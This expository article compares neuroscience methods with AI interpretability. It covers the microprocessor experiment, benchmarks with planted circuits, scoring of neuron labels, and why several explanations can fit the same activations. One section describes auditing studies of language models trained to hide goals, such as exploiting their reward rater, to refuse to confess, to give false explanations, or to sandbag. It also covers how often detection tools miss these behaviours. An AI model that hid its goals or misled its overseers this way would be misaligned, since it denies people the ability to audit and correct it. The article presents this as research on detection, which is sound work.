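Interventions are also far more precise in a network than in a brain. Neuroscientists can silence neurons with light, but a researcher can set any activation in a network to any value, or edit a single connection. If someone copies a network, changes one weight in the copy and gives both versions the same text, any difference between their outputs must come from that weight. No animal experiment can match this, because nobody can make two brains that differ by only one synapse. In a more ambitious case that Olah describes, researchers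 rewrote a large part of an image network by hand and inserted their version into the original.

Some of these advantages shrink as networks grow. Olah's main example is InceptionV1, an image-recognition network whose early visual layers have only about 1,000 distinct neurons, compared with roughly 150 million neurons in human V1. A person could examine all 1,000, but examining every neuron in a large language model isn't practical. According to *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), Olah nevertheless argued to neuroscientists at a 2026 conference that language models are easier to study than brains, so if researchers can't understand the models, they probably can't understand the brain either.

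### Neuroscience methods on a fully recorded chip

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested how much standard neuroscience methods reveal about a system when researchers can record all of it. They chose the MOS 6502, a processor used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an Atari games console. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope, worked out how its 3,510 transistors were connected and built a simulation that gave the state of every transistor and wire. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

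Engineers understand this chip at every level. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and moves or combines numbers held in small stores called registers. The circuits that add those numbers are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. So Jonas and Kording could compare each method's results with a known answer.

They first analyzed the wiring with an algorithm that groups cells by their connections. It sorted the transistors in one region into several types, some of which matched real differences in how the circuit used them. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups didn't explain how the chip works.

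Next they disabled the transistors one at a time, as a neuroscientist might study brain damage, and checked whether each game still produced its first image. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, while disabling any one of another 1,565 had no effect. A further 186 each stopped only one game when disabled. These transistors perform simple operations such as addition that aren't specific to any game, so a researcher who called some of them "Donkey Kong transistors" would be mistaken.

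Jonas and Kording also counted each time a transistor switched from off to on as a spike, and compared its spike rate with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors seemed strongly tuned to brightness, as a visual neuron might be, but none of the five examples they examined was directly related to it. The apparent tuning probably came from differences between stages of the game.

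They added up the switching in each region of the chip and smoothed it over time, as a counterpart to field potentials and BOLD. The result resembled brain recordings, with rhythms that differed from region to region. These rhythms were by-products of the chip's activity and revealed little about how it processed information.

Jonas and Kording calculated the chip's regional signal from its transistors, so they knew exactly how the two were related. Neuroscientists have spent decades trying to establish the equivalent relationship between BOLD and neural activity. But knowing this relationship for the chip would not have shown them that the chip adds numbers.

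Two further methods did better. Granger causality tests whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's future activity. It correctly indicated that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations, but in Pitfall it failed to detect the influence in the other direction. The second method summarised the activity of all the transistors as six patterns over time. Some of these closely followed the chip's clock or the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory, but Jonas and Kording could identify those signals only by comparing the patterns with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew.

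### Whether a chip is a fair substitute for a brain

Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* (2016) reports that when Jonas presented the work at a workshop, some neuroscientists said they had the same idea years earlier and others accused him of attacking a straw man. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, agreed that current methods might never show how the brain computes. Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". A chip runs any program on the same fixed hardware, whereas learning changes the brain's connections. Brains also have many redundant circuits that can take over when others fail.

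*Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, an essay by a neuroscientist, gives a more specific reason why the methods might have failed. Engineers design a chip in separate layers, so game programmers and transistor designers can ignore each other's work. There is therefore little reason for one transistor's activity to correspond to anything on the screen. Development and learning shape a brain gradually, as training shapes a network, and each small adjustment depends on how the whole system performs. The essay suggests that this ties internal activity more closely to the outside world, and points out that researchers have found many interpretable units in networks and can use them to steer behaviour.

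This is a good reason not to assume that methods that failed on a chip will fail on a trained network. But even in a trained network, a unit's responses can be misleading. In The Transmitter's *Can an emerging field called ‘neural systems understanding’ explain the brain?*, Lindsay describes artificial neurons that responded only to particular objects, like the hypothetical brain cell that fires only when a person sees their grandmother. Lindsay's team then followed the flow of information from layer to layer, and discovered that such neurons played no part in how well the network as a whole recognised objects.

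Jonas and Kording also acknowledge limits in their test. They recorded the chip only as it started three games, and each game used many operations at once. If they had made the chip repeat a single calculation, disabling transistors might have been more informative. They don't claim that results from a processor automatically apply to brains, but they see little reason to expect the same methods to work better there. The experiment is strongest as a counterexample to the idea that complete and accurate recordings, even combined with thousands of interventions, guarantee an explanation.

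Jonas and Kording recommend testing methods on systems that people already understand. Lindsay prefers trained networks, partly because their units resemble neurons more than transistors do, and partly because nobody knows in advance how a trained network works. Researchers who know what they should find may steer the analysis towards it, or test only the simple mechanisms they already have in mind. Lindsay suggests that they instead use the method to form a hypothesis, then test it with new experiments on the network.

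Testing an explanation on predictions made in advance would guard against hindsight, but a wrong explanation can still predict correctly, especially if several explanations fit the same activations. If an engineer has planted a mechanism in the network, researchers can check the explanation itself against that mechanism, as they check a spike-sorting program's output against a pipette recording.

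## Testing interpretability methods on networks with known answers

A planted mechanism is the closest thing in a neural network to a reference electrode. Researchers also knew how the chip worked in the microprocessor study, but a chip has little in common with a trained network. They have since planted known answers in networks ranging from tiny transformers to language models with 70 billion weights. They know what each component does in the small networks, but usually know only how the model behaves in the large ones.

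### Programs compiled into a transformer

A compiler called Tracr turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The programs are written in RASP, a language designed around the operations a transformer can perform. The resulting network is not trained, so its mechanism is exactly the one in the program.

Such networks are also very unnatural. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) reports that most of their weights and activations are zero, that they have no superposition, and that they use only a small part of their capacity. An interpretability method could succeed on them just by finding the few nonzero weights and activations, then fail on a network that learned its weights from data.

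Gupta and colleagues therefore trained new networks to follow Tracr's programs. The networks had to produce the correct answers using the components that the researchers had chosen. Suppose the program computes (a + b) × c, and the researchers assign the sum a + b to one attention head. On a first input, with a = 1, b = 2 and c = 4, the answer is 12. On a second input, with a = 5 and b = 1, the sum is 6. The researchers run the network on the first input but replace the chosen head's activations with those from the second. This form of activation patching is called an interchange intervention. If the head carries the sum, the answer should change to 6 × 4 = 24.

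The training penalises the network for three kinds of error:

- Behaviour: without any intervention, the network doesn't answer 12.
- Interchange: after a swap in the assigned head, it doesn't answer 24.
- Strictness: after a swap in a component with no assigned role, it no longer answers 12.

In symbols, the total penalty is

L = L(behaviour) + L(interchange) + w × L(strictness)

where w was between 0.4 and 10, depending on the task. For the 16 main networks, training continued until every swap gave the right result on inputs held out from training.

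The strictness penalty was the new part. Without it, a component outside the plan can take over some of the calculation even though the assigned head behaves correctly. When Gupta and colleagues trained networks without this penalty, components outside the planned circuit did affect the output. (A circuit is the set of components and connections that carry out a task.)

Of the collection's 86 networks, 85 follow Tracr programs and one follows a simplified circuit for a language task, in which the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". In a comparison on one task, the trained network's weight distribution was similar to an ordinary network's, and much closer to it than the Tracr network's was.

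The team then tested five circuit-finding methods on the 16 main networks. It scored each by how well it ranked true connections above false ones, with 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.5 for random guessing. The best method was ACDC, which tests connections by removing them and keeps those whose removal changes the output. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, which estimates each connection's effect from gradients computed at several points between two inputs, was faster and did about as well. Plain edge attribution patching, which uses a single gradient, did poorly. ACDC also clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns which components the network can do without. An earlier comparison had found little difference between the two, but it used circuits that people had worked out by hand rather than known answers.

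The way the team planted the circuits may partly explain this ranking. Gradients in these networks were unusually small, possibly because the networks were trained to perfect scores, and this could have handicapped methods that depend on gradients. The planted circuits are also correct only for certain interventions. When the researchers set components to zero instead of swapping or averaging their activations, some components outside the circuit also affected the output. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits may therefore not be entirely correct, though many researchers consider zeroing unreliable.

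A successor, *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), tests whether AI agents can explain a circuit in addition to finding it. It uses 84 of these semi-synthetic circuits and adds descriptions of what 163 components do. Each component's role follows from the original program, so researchers can mark an agent's explanation right or wrong.

### A known function without a known circuit

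Researchers can know what function a network computes without knowing how it computes it. In a 2026 experiment, researchers trained tiny networks to compute logic gates such as XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One network had two hidden layers of two neurons each, giving it ten connections. There are at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways of keeping or removing those connections, few enough to try them all.

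The researchers ran each possible subcircuit on its own with all four possible inputs. Several gave the right answer every time, including some that used different neurons and did not contain one another. Choosing the smallest could still leave more than one candidate, because two subcircuits could have the same number of connections arranged differently.

Harder tests didn't identify a single best subcircuit either. The researchers added noise to the inputs, compared the size of the outputs as well as their sign, and tried values far outside the training data, such as (0, 10) instead of (0, 1). The two leading subcircuits were still too similar to tell apart. In a second network, trained without noise, one subcircuit was more robust to noise and another did better on distant inputs. Some of its subcircuits outperformed the full network on noisy inputs.

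These researchers knew the function exactly but, unlike Gupta and colleagues, had not assigned it to particular neurons. A method that returned any of the successful subcircuits would therefore look correct on the four inputs, and there was no known correct subcircuit to check it against. The experiment compared only inputs and outputs, so interventions inside the network might still distinguish between these subcircuits.

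### What a benchmark of ordinary language models can score

Researchers usually score an explanation of a naturally trained language model by its causal effect, because the correct explanation isn't known. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, combined this approach with one planted circuit. It used four open language models, ranging from GPT-2 Small (117 million weights) to Llama-3.1 (8 billion). The tasks were the Mary-and-John sentences, simple arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions.

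One track of the benchmark tests methods that find circuits. For each proposed circuit C, the researchers replace the activations of everything outside it with activations from an altered prompt. They then calculate

faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

where m is the strength of the model's preference for the right answer over the answer to the altered prompt, N is the full network, and ∅ is the network with every component replaced. If the preference is 5 for the full network, 1 for the empty circuit and 4 for the proposed one, faithfulness is 3/4.

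A large circuit can score well just by including nearly everything. Mueller and colleagues therefore measured faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the network's connections to all of them. They summarised the results as the average distance from 1, so a lower figure is better. They could apply a different test to one further network, which they had trained, using the approach of Gupta and colleagues, to contain a known circuit for the Mary-and-John task. There they scored methods by how well they ranked the true connections. Some of the results were:

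| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2 Small, same task (lower is better) | Llama-3.1, same task (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Direct patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | Not run |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients (activations) | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients (inputs) | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
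| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.83 |

Attribution patching with integrated gradients did well on both kinds of test. Direct patching gave the best result for GPT-2 but ranked the connections of the known circuit worse than chance. Information flow routes, which measures the similarity of vectors without intervening on the network, did fairly well on the known circuit but worse than chance on Llama. Mueller and colleagues ran direct patching on fewer examples because it is slow, and a single planted network is little evidence. Still, these results give no reason to assume that a method with a high causal score has found the true circuit.

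The benchmark's other track tests whether a method can find where a model stores a particular quantity. The researchers propose an algorithm, such as adding two numbers by carrying the one. The carry is 1 in 17 + 25 and 0 in 30 + 47. If some features hold the carry, copying their values from the second sum into the first should change the model's answer from 42 to 32. The score is the percentage of such swaps in which the model's answer matches the algorithm's.

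Distributed alignment search did best overall. It learns directions in the activations that make the swaps work, so it is trained on the same measure the benchmark uses for scoring. For the continent of a city in Gemma-2, it averaged 75 per cent across layers, compared with 66 per cent for selecting individual neurons and 64 per cent for selecting sparse autoencoder features. Across the tasks, autoencoder features were generally no better than neurons, although they were meant to be an improvement.

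Every method did poorly on the carry. The results for Gemma-2 were no better than chance, and the best layer in Llama reached 65 per cent. Mueller and colleagues point out that these models may not have a carry variable, or may represent it in a form the methods can't detect. Because the carry wasn't planted in these models, a low score could mean either that the method is bad or that the hypothesis about the model is wrong.

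Scores have improved since the benchmark's release. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), combining several circuit-finding methods and filtering out components with unstable effects both helped. Nonlinear methods substantially improved the search for causal variables. But most of these gains are in causal scores, so they don't show that the methods are closer to recovering a known mechanism.

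### Checking the score as well as the label

A test with known answers can also reveal problems in the scoring rule. Suppose a neuron is active on sentences about Texan cities, and a researcher tries three labels for it on six sentences, two about Dallas and one each about Houston, Miami, Paris and Oslo.

| Label | Recall | Precision | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Texan cities | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
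| Cities | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

As in spike sorting, recall falls when the label misses active sentences, and precision falls when it includes inactive ones. "Texan cities" therefore gets the same recall as "cities" and the same precision as "Dallas". The overlap counts both kinds of error, like the accuracy score for spike-sorting programs, and is highest for the right label, "Texan cities".

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) describes two checks on scores of how well a label describes a neuron. One randomly removes half of the inputs a correct label applies to, which makes it too narrow, and the other randomly adds inputs until the label covers twice as many, which makes it too broad. A useful score should fall in both cases.

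Only 5 of 18 scores passed by falling for more than 90 per cent of neurons in every test: correlation, cosine similarity, the overlap measure, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall), and the area under the precision-recall curve. Recall never fell when the label became too broad. This matters because researchers often show people the inputs that activate a neuron most and ask whether the label fits, which measures only recall.

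Most failures came from rare concepts. If a feature is active on 1,000 of a million texts and a label covers those plus another 1,000, the label is twice as broad as it should be but still correct for 99.9 per cent of the texts. Sampling can create the same problem. Correlation passed on a random sample but failed on a commonly used mixture in which half the inputs were the neuron's strongest activators.

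Oikarinen and colleagues also used neurons with a known function, such as those in the last layer of an image classifier, where training assigns a category to each neuron. They measured how consistently each score ranked correct labels above incorrect ones. Correlation did best, at 0.88 out of 1, while recall reached 0.67. They describe passing the two checks as necessary but not sufficient. The checks cover only which inputs activate a neuron, not its effect on the network's answer.

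### Hidden behaviours in language models

Engineers can't yet write a detailed mechanism into a large language model by hand, but they can train it to behave in a particular way. Researchers call the result a model organism, after the animals that biologists study in place of people. Investigators who haven't been told what the behaviour is then try to find it.

In a 2025 auditing game run by Marks and colleagues, four human teams investigated a language model with a hidden goal of exploiting the system that rated its answers. Three teams found the goal, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). People can't play such a game again once they know the answer, so AuditBench uses an AI agent as the investigator. The benchmark contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. The researchers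 also trained the models not to confess.

The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and could make ten guesses at the end of each run. It succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0 per cent with the best tool, which did not examine the model's internals. That tool used a second AI model to write many varied openings for the target model to continue as plain text. The continuations often revealed what the target model had learned in training.

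Tools that read or changed the model's activations did less well, and how much they helped depended on how the researchers had trained the behaviour. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models trained with documents describing the behaviour and with the weaker training against confession. They lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models with the stronger training against confession.

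A single success with an internal tool can be misleading. In one group of runs, the agent found a model's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts with sparse autoencoder features, compared with 1 of 16 through chat. But with two of the tools that only used prompts, it found the bias in 15 of 16. A failure can also be misleading, because the agent may not use the evidence well. Features related to programming tests suggested that a model cheated on them, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour.

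Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, separated the value of internal access from the value of asking good questions. They trained 720 copies of a small language model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten pieces of information. Each copy followed a hidden rule that used one to four of them. Some copies also learned to explain their rule honestly, some to give a false explanation, and some received no training in explanation. An AI agent saw ten of the model's decisions and had to predict the rest. Its average accuracy, in per cent, was:

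| What the agent saw besides the ten decisions | Honest explanations | No explanation training | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 81.8 | 76.4 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.4 | 79.7 | 78.7 |
| Simple gradients | 75.8 | 77.9 | 77.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 72.0 | 74.9 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7 | 73.3 | 75.5 |

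When the model explained itself honestly, asking it was the best approach. Otherwise, relevance patching, a refined gradient method, helped most, especially in identifying which pieces of information the rule used. On models without explanation training, the F1 score for this task was 78.4 per cent with relevance patching and 61.6 per cent without any tool.

Zhong and colleagues also examined what the tools were measuring. Relevance patching gave higher scores to information that affected the decision. The logit lens converts intermediate activations into likely output words, and its scores mostly depended on the kind of information, whether or not the model used it.

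Even here, the researchers know the rule but not how the weights encode it. They don't claim that the model contains a decision tree like the one they used to generate the training data. Similarly, an animal trainer may know that a rat has learned to press a lever when a bell rings, but not which neurons are responsible. Researchers can check whether the model considers the car's price, but they can't check whether a particular feature carries the price to the decision unless they also test that feature by intervention.

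### How many flags are correct

Many of these tests include only models with a planted behaviour, so they don't show how often a method raises a false alarm. Suppose that 10 of 100 models have a hidden behaviour. A method flags 9 of them, along with 18 of the 90 others:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the behaviour | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Doesn't have it | 18 | 72 | 90 |
| Total | 27 | 73 | 100 |

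The method detects 90 per cent of the models with the behaviour, but only 9 of its 27 flags are correct. A researcher who tested it only on the ten planted models would find the 90 per cent detection rate but miss the 18 false positives.

The share of correct flags also depends on how common the behaviour is. If p is the proportion of models that have it, then

share of flags that are correct = 0.9p / [0.9p + 0.2(1 − p)]

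where 0.9 is the detection rate and 0.2 the false-alarm rate (18 of 90). If half the models have the behaviour, 82 per cent of flags are correct. If one in a hundred has it, only about 4 per cent are. The same method would still be useful for ruling models out, since only 1 of the 73 unflagged models in the table has the behaviour.

False alarms are also a practical problem. In one phase of an exercise described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), investigators wrongly flagged all three harmless models they examined.

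### From planted to natural behaviour

A method that finds planted behaviours may be detecting side effects of how they were planted. To test this in *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) gave small language models one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They trained each quirk in seven ways and adjusted the training so that nearly all versions showed it about equally often. They then tried to detect the quirks with four tools that examine a model's internals.

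The tools' success varied greatly between models that behaved alike. No training method consistently made detection easiest across quirks, tools and types of model. But quirks were often harder to find when the researchers mixed the relevant examples into a normal stage of the model's training instead of adding them afterwards. They were harder still to find when a model had learned them by imitating another model's answers. A high detection rate on one set of models with planted quirks may therefore depend as much on the training method as on the tool.

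Planting a behaviour does not always make it too easy to detect, so results on planted models are not always an upper limit. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found one reason, which is that training a model on one narrow behaviour can also damage its other abilities. Among 19 of the models with harmless quirks, the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76) and conversational ability (0.61).

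Wang and colleagues also retrained 80 of the car-buying models, using pairs of better and worse answers instead of single correct ones. The original models had scored only 86 per cent as high as the base model on conversation, and retraining recovered much of the loss. Models that improved more in general ability tended to become easier to read with the logit lens. These are correlations, so the general damage may not have made the behaviour harder to read. But they show that a tool can fail on a model with a planted behaviour for reasons that might not apply to an undamaged model.

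One remedy is to move the trained model part of the way back towards the original:

new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × trained weights

The planted behaviour and any damage are fully present when q = 1 and gone when q = 0. Researchers can look for a value in between that keeps the behaviour while restoring most of the model's other abilities.

A more direct test of transfer uses behaviour that nobody planted. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) searched for unexpected responses to ordinary prompts, then edited the prompts to find what caused them. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misread a line of code that produced random numbers from 2 to 11, usually giving the range as 2 to 9. The code called its two settings "max" and "min". The model made the mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the settings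 "a" and "b".

Each edit provides a known answer about a natural behaviour. The researchers gave an AI agent the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the response. The correct answer was yes if the edit had changed the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and no if the change was at most 15. Some agents could also use one of three tools that read the target model's activations. Two describe the activations in ordinary language, and the third lists sparse autoencoder features.

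None of the tools improved the agent's predictions, although all three had helped find planted behaviours in earlier tests. The result held for two target models and for agents based on AI models from three companies. An overnight search for better prompts and settings made no difference.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted behaviours are easier to investigate because they often leave traces inside the model that are unrelated to the prompt. If a model has learned to keep a word secret, for example, that word may be active even on unrelated prompts, and an investigator can look for it there. In the random-number example, the cause is already in the prompt. The tools' outputs usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. For one of the language tools, the output explicitly described the causal link for only 0.6 per cent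 of the edits that had changed the behaviour.

This is strong evidence against assuming that success on planted models will carry over, but it doesn't cover every method. The agents could read activations but not change them, because changing them would have come close to running the experiment they were supposed to predict. Some effects may be impossible to predict without trying the edit, so nobody knows how accurate a perfect tool could have been. The causes were also limited to those that a change to the prompt could reveal, so a tool might still help with a cause that no such change isolates, such as a model's unstated suspicion that it is being tested.

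Gupta et al. and Zhong et al. both argue that a method which fails on their simple networks is unlikely to work on harder, natural ones. This is reasonable if the method is at fault, but a sound method could also fail because of the unusually small gradients in one set of networks or the lost abilities in another. Before rejecting or trusting a method, researchers should test it on networks with the same planted answer but different training. They should also test it on networks in which there is nothing to find before trusting it.

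## Why several explanations can fit the same activations

In a famous example from neuroscience, an analysis produced statistically significant results when there was nothing to find. For *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. They then compared the signal during the photographs with the signal at rest in each of 8,064 voxels. Sixteen voxels passed a common significance threshold (p < 0.001), and several of them formed a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

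Noise alone should cross the threshold in about one voxel in a thousand, so 8,064 voxels should produce about eight false positives on average. The actual number can be well above or below eight, because analysts smooth the images, which makes neighbouring voxels tend to cross the threshold together.

The simplest correction divides the accepted error rate by the number of tests, so each voxel would need a p-value below 0.05/8,064, or about 0.000006. Bennett and colleagues used two less strict corrections and found no significant voxels with either, even when they raised the accepted error rate from 5 to 25 per cent. In the journal version of the study, they also checked how many fMRI papers from 2008 had made such a correction. The share was 74 per cent in *NeuroImage* (193 of 260) and ranged from 60 to 75 per cent in four other journals.

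### A random network that seemed to recognise sentiment

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar experiment on the language model BERT. The researchers gave it random weights, so it had learned nothing, and ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews. They averaged the activations over each sentence and looked for patterns that correlated with whether the review was positive or negative. Several patterns in several layers correlated at p < 0.05.

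Those correlations are like the salmon's voxels, and a correction for the number of tests should remove them. But a probe trained on the same activations also did better than chance at classifying review sentences left out of its training. A statistical correction would not necessarily remove this result, because it may not be due to chance. A network with random weights still gives each word its own list of numbers, so a sentence containing "awful" produces different activations from one containing "superb", and a probe can learn the difference. The activations therefore carry information about sentiment that comes from the words rather than from anything the network learned.

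### Four ways an explanation can fail

The same paper distinguishes four problems that researchers often group together:

- Estimation error: the result depends on chance or on arbitrary choices in the analysis. The salmon's 16 voxels are an example.
- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly. Suppose a network marks irony by activating exactly one of two neurons. A probe that takes a weighted sum of the two can classify at most three of the four on-off combinations correctly, however many sentences it sees.
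- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well, as when different mixtures of two neural populations produce the same blood signal.
- Mismatch between measurement and claim: a researcher measures one thing and reports another, for example by citing a probe's accuracy as evidence that the network computes sentiment.

Ordinary statistics can deal with estimation error, and comparison with random networks exposes many mismatches. Misspecification is visible because the fit stays poor. Non-identifiability is harder to fix because all the competing explanations will fit more data of the same kind equally well.

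To define it precisely, the paper treats an explanation e as a simplified model that answers questions about the network, such as what the network will output if someone sets the Dallas feature to zero. Its error is

L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, answer predicted by e)

where D measures how far apart two answers are. The explanation is identifiable if only one of the permitted explanations has the lowest possible error. Identifiability therefore depends on which questions researchers ask, which explanations they allow and how they measure error, as well as on the network.

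In practice, estimation error and non-identifiability can be hard to tell apart. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that evidence about circuits does not hold up under equally defensible changes to the analysis. This looks like estimation error, but the paper acknowledges a strong objection, that the search may pick a different circuit each time from a set of equally good ones.

### Two paths to one output

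Several explanations can fit the same activations, a problem called non-identifiability, for two reasons. The first is underspecification, where the evidence is too limited to decide between explanations, even if only one is true. For example, two probes might use different directions in a layer and still classify every test sentence correctly. Underspecification mainly affects methods that predict something from activations, including probes and sparse autoencoders. The second is overdetermination, where the network contains several mechanisms, each of which can produce the behaviour on its own. This mainly affects methods that remove or replace components.

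*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal case of overdetermination. A network has one input, X, which is 0 or 1. Two components, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1:

A = X, B = X, Y = A or B

Setting either A or B to zero changes nothing, because the other still carries the input to the output. A researcher who removed one component at a time would conclude that neither matters, but removing both leaves the output at 0 for every input.

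A researcher who instead looks for a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour will find three: A alone, B alone, and both together. Choosing the smallest circuit leaves a tie between A and B. Swapping them leaves the network unchanged, so no property of the network can break the tie.

To settle the matter, the researcher can instead set the input to 0 and force one component to 1, the value it would have had on the other input. The real network then outputs 1, whichever component the researcher chose.

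| Proposed circuit | Normal inputs | Prediction with A forced to 1 | Prediction with B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | Correct | 1 (correct) | 0 (wrong) |
| B only | Correct | 0 (wrong) | 1 (correct) |
| A and B | Correct | 1 (correct) | 1 (correct) |
| Neither | Wrong when X = 1 | 0 (wrong) | 0 (wrong) |

The difference between these circuits matters in practice. If Y were a harmful behaviour, an engineer who found and deleted path A would not have removed the behaviour. The interventions to try are obvious in this example, but in a large network a backup path may operate only in some contexts, so researchers may not know where to look for it.

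### Interpretable features in random language models

Sparse autoencoders can also find features in a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained them on Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. For each size, they compared the trained model with three randomised versions. In a further control, they replaced the input with fresh noise for every word, so a repeated word had a different input each time.

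The team scored 100 features from each autoencoder. Another language model wrote an explanation of each feature, then used the explanation to judge whether words highlighted in other texts activated the feature.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. The gap between the two versions was wider in the smallest models. An earlier study of single-layer networks also found that such scores separated trained from randomised versions well.

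The randomised models' features were mostly simple. One was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", so it tracked a string of letters whose meaning differed each time. A random network could have a similar feature for "Dallas". An explanation such as "the word Dallas" would score well, even though the network had learned nothing about the city or Texas.

Heap and colleagues found a measure that did separate the networks. For each feature, they calculated the entropy

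H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on each token. A feature active on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if the features became more abstract. In the randomised models it tended to be lower and did not show this rise.

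Heap and colleagues found that a high average score doesn't show that an autoencoder's features came from training. They do not conclude that autoencoders learn nothing more from a trained model than from a random one, and they tested only one family of models.

### Thousands of explanations for one logic gate

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how many explanations fit a network small enough to search exhaustively. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, and they trained it on XOR, the logic gate also used in the 2026 subcircuit experiment.

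They first looked for circuits that computed XOR on their own, and found 85 that made no errors. Then they tried to interpret each neuron in those circuits as a logic gate. Even a single neuron can match more than one gate. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 1 when both are. The neuron computes OR if a researcher counts everything above 0.25 as "on", but AND if the cut-off is 0.75. On average, each circuit had 535.8 consistent interpretations, for a total of 45,543.

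The team also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that implemented it. Several algorithms compute XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, while another checks separately for "only the first" and "only the second". The team used interchange interventions to test just two algorithms. Both passed every test, in 159 placements within the same network.

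Increasing the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. Every network had more than one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, which offers some hope for language models that have to do many things with the same weights.

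Some of the explanations in these counts differ only in where they place the same algorithm, and those differences may not always matter. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion weights also have different circuits for the same task, but that these circuits are functionally interchangeable. A researcher could mistake them for separate circuits that the model uses for different kinds of text.

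The number of alternatives also seems to depend on the question. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) describes tests of every subset of the neurons that an explanation would normally name, in three families of pretrained language models. Alternatives were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. Non-identifiability therefore occurs in language models as well as toy networks, but its extent in a toy network is a poor guide to its extent in a particular language model.

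### An algorithm fitted to a random network

Interchange interventions can also fail if the method is too flexible. To test whether a network follows an algorithm, researchers need a map that translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables and back. They usually restrict the map to linear functions, which means looking for directions in the activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) examined what happens without that restriction in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*.

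They proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, a suitable map can match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves it. The main assumptions are that each layer retains enough information to identify the exact input, and that for any required output, each layer has some activations that produce it. An unrestricted map can then recover the input from the activations, calculate the algorithm's answer, and write back activations that make the network give that answer, so the researcher attributes to the network a calculation that the map performed.

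Sutter and colleagues showed that such maps can be learned in practice, even for networks that can't do the task. They used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million weights and sentences like the one about Mary and John. The proposed algorithm's one internal variable recorded whether the giver was the first or second person named. With random weights, models of every size matched the algorithm in 100 per cent of interventions. In a simpler task about whether pairs of inputs were equal, a small network with random weights reached over 80 per cent.

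Linear maps gave more sensible results. In the largest model, their accuracy rose as the model improved at the task during training. But they sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so even a linear map may learn part of the task.

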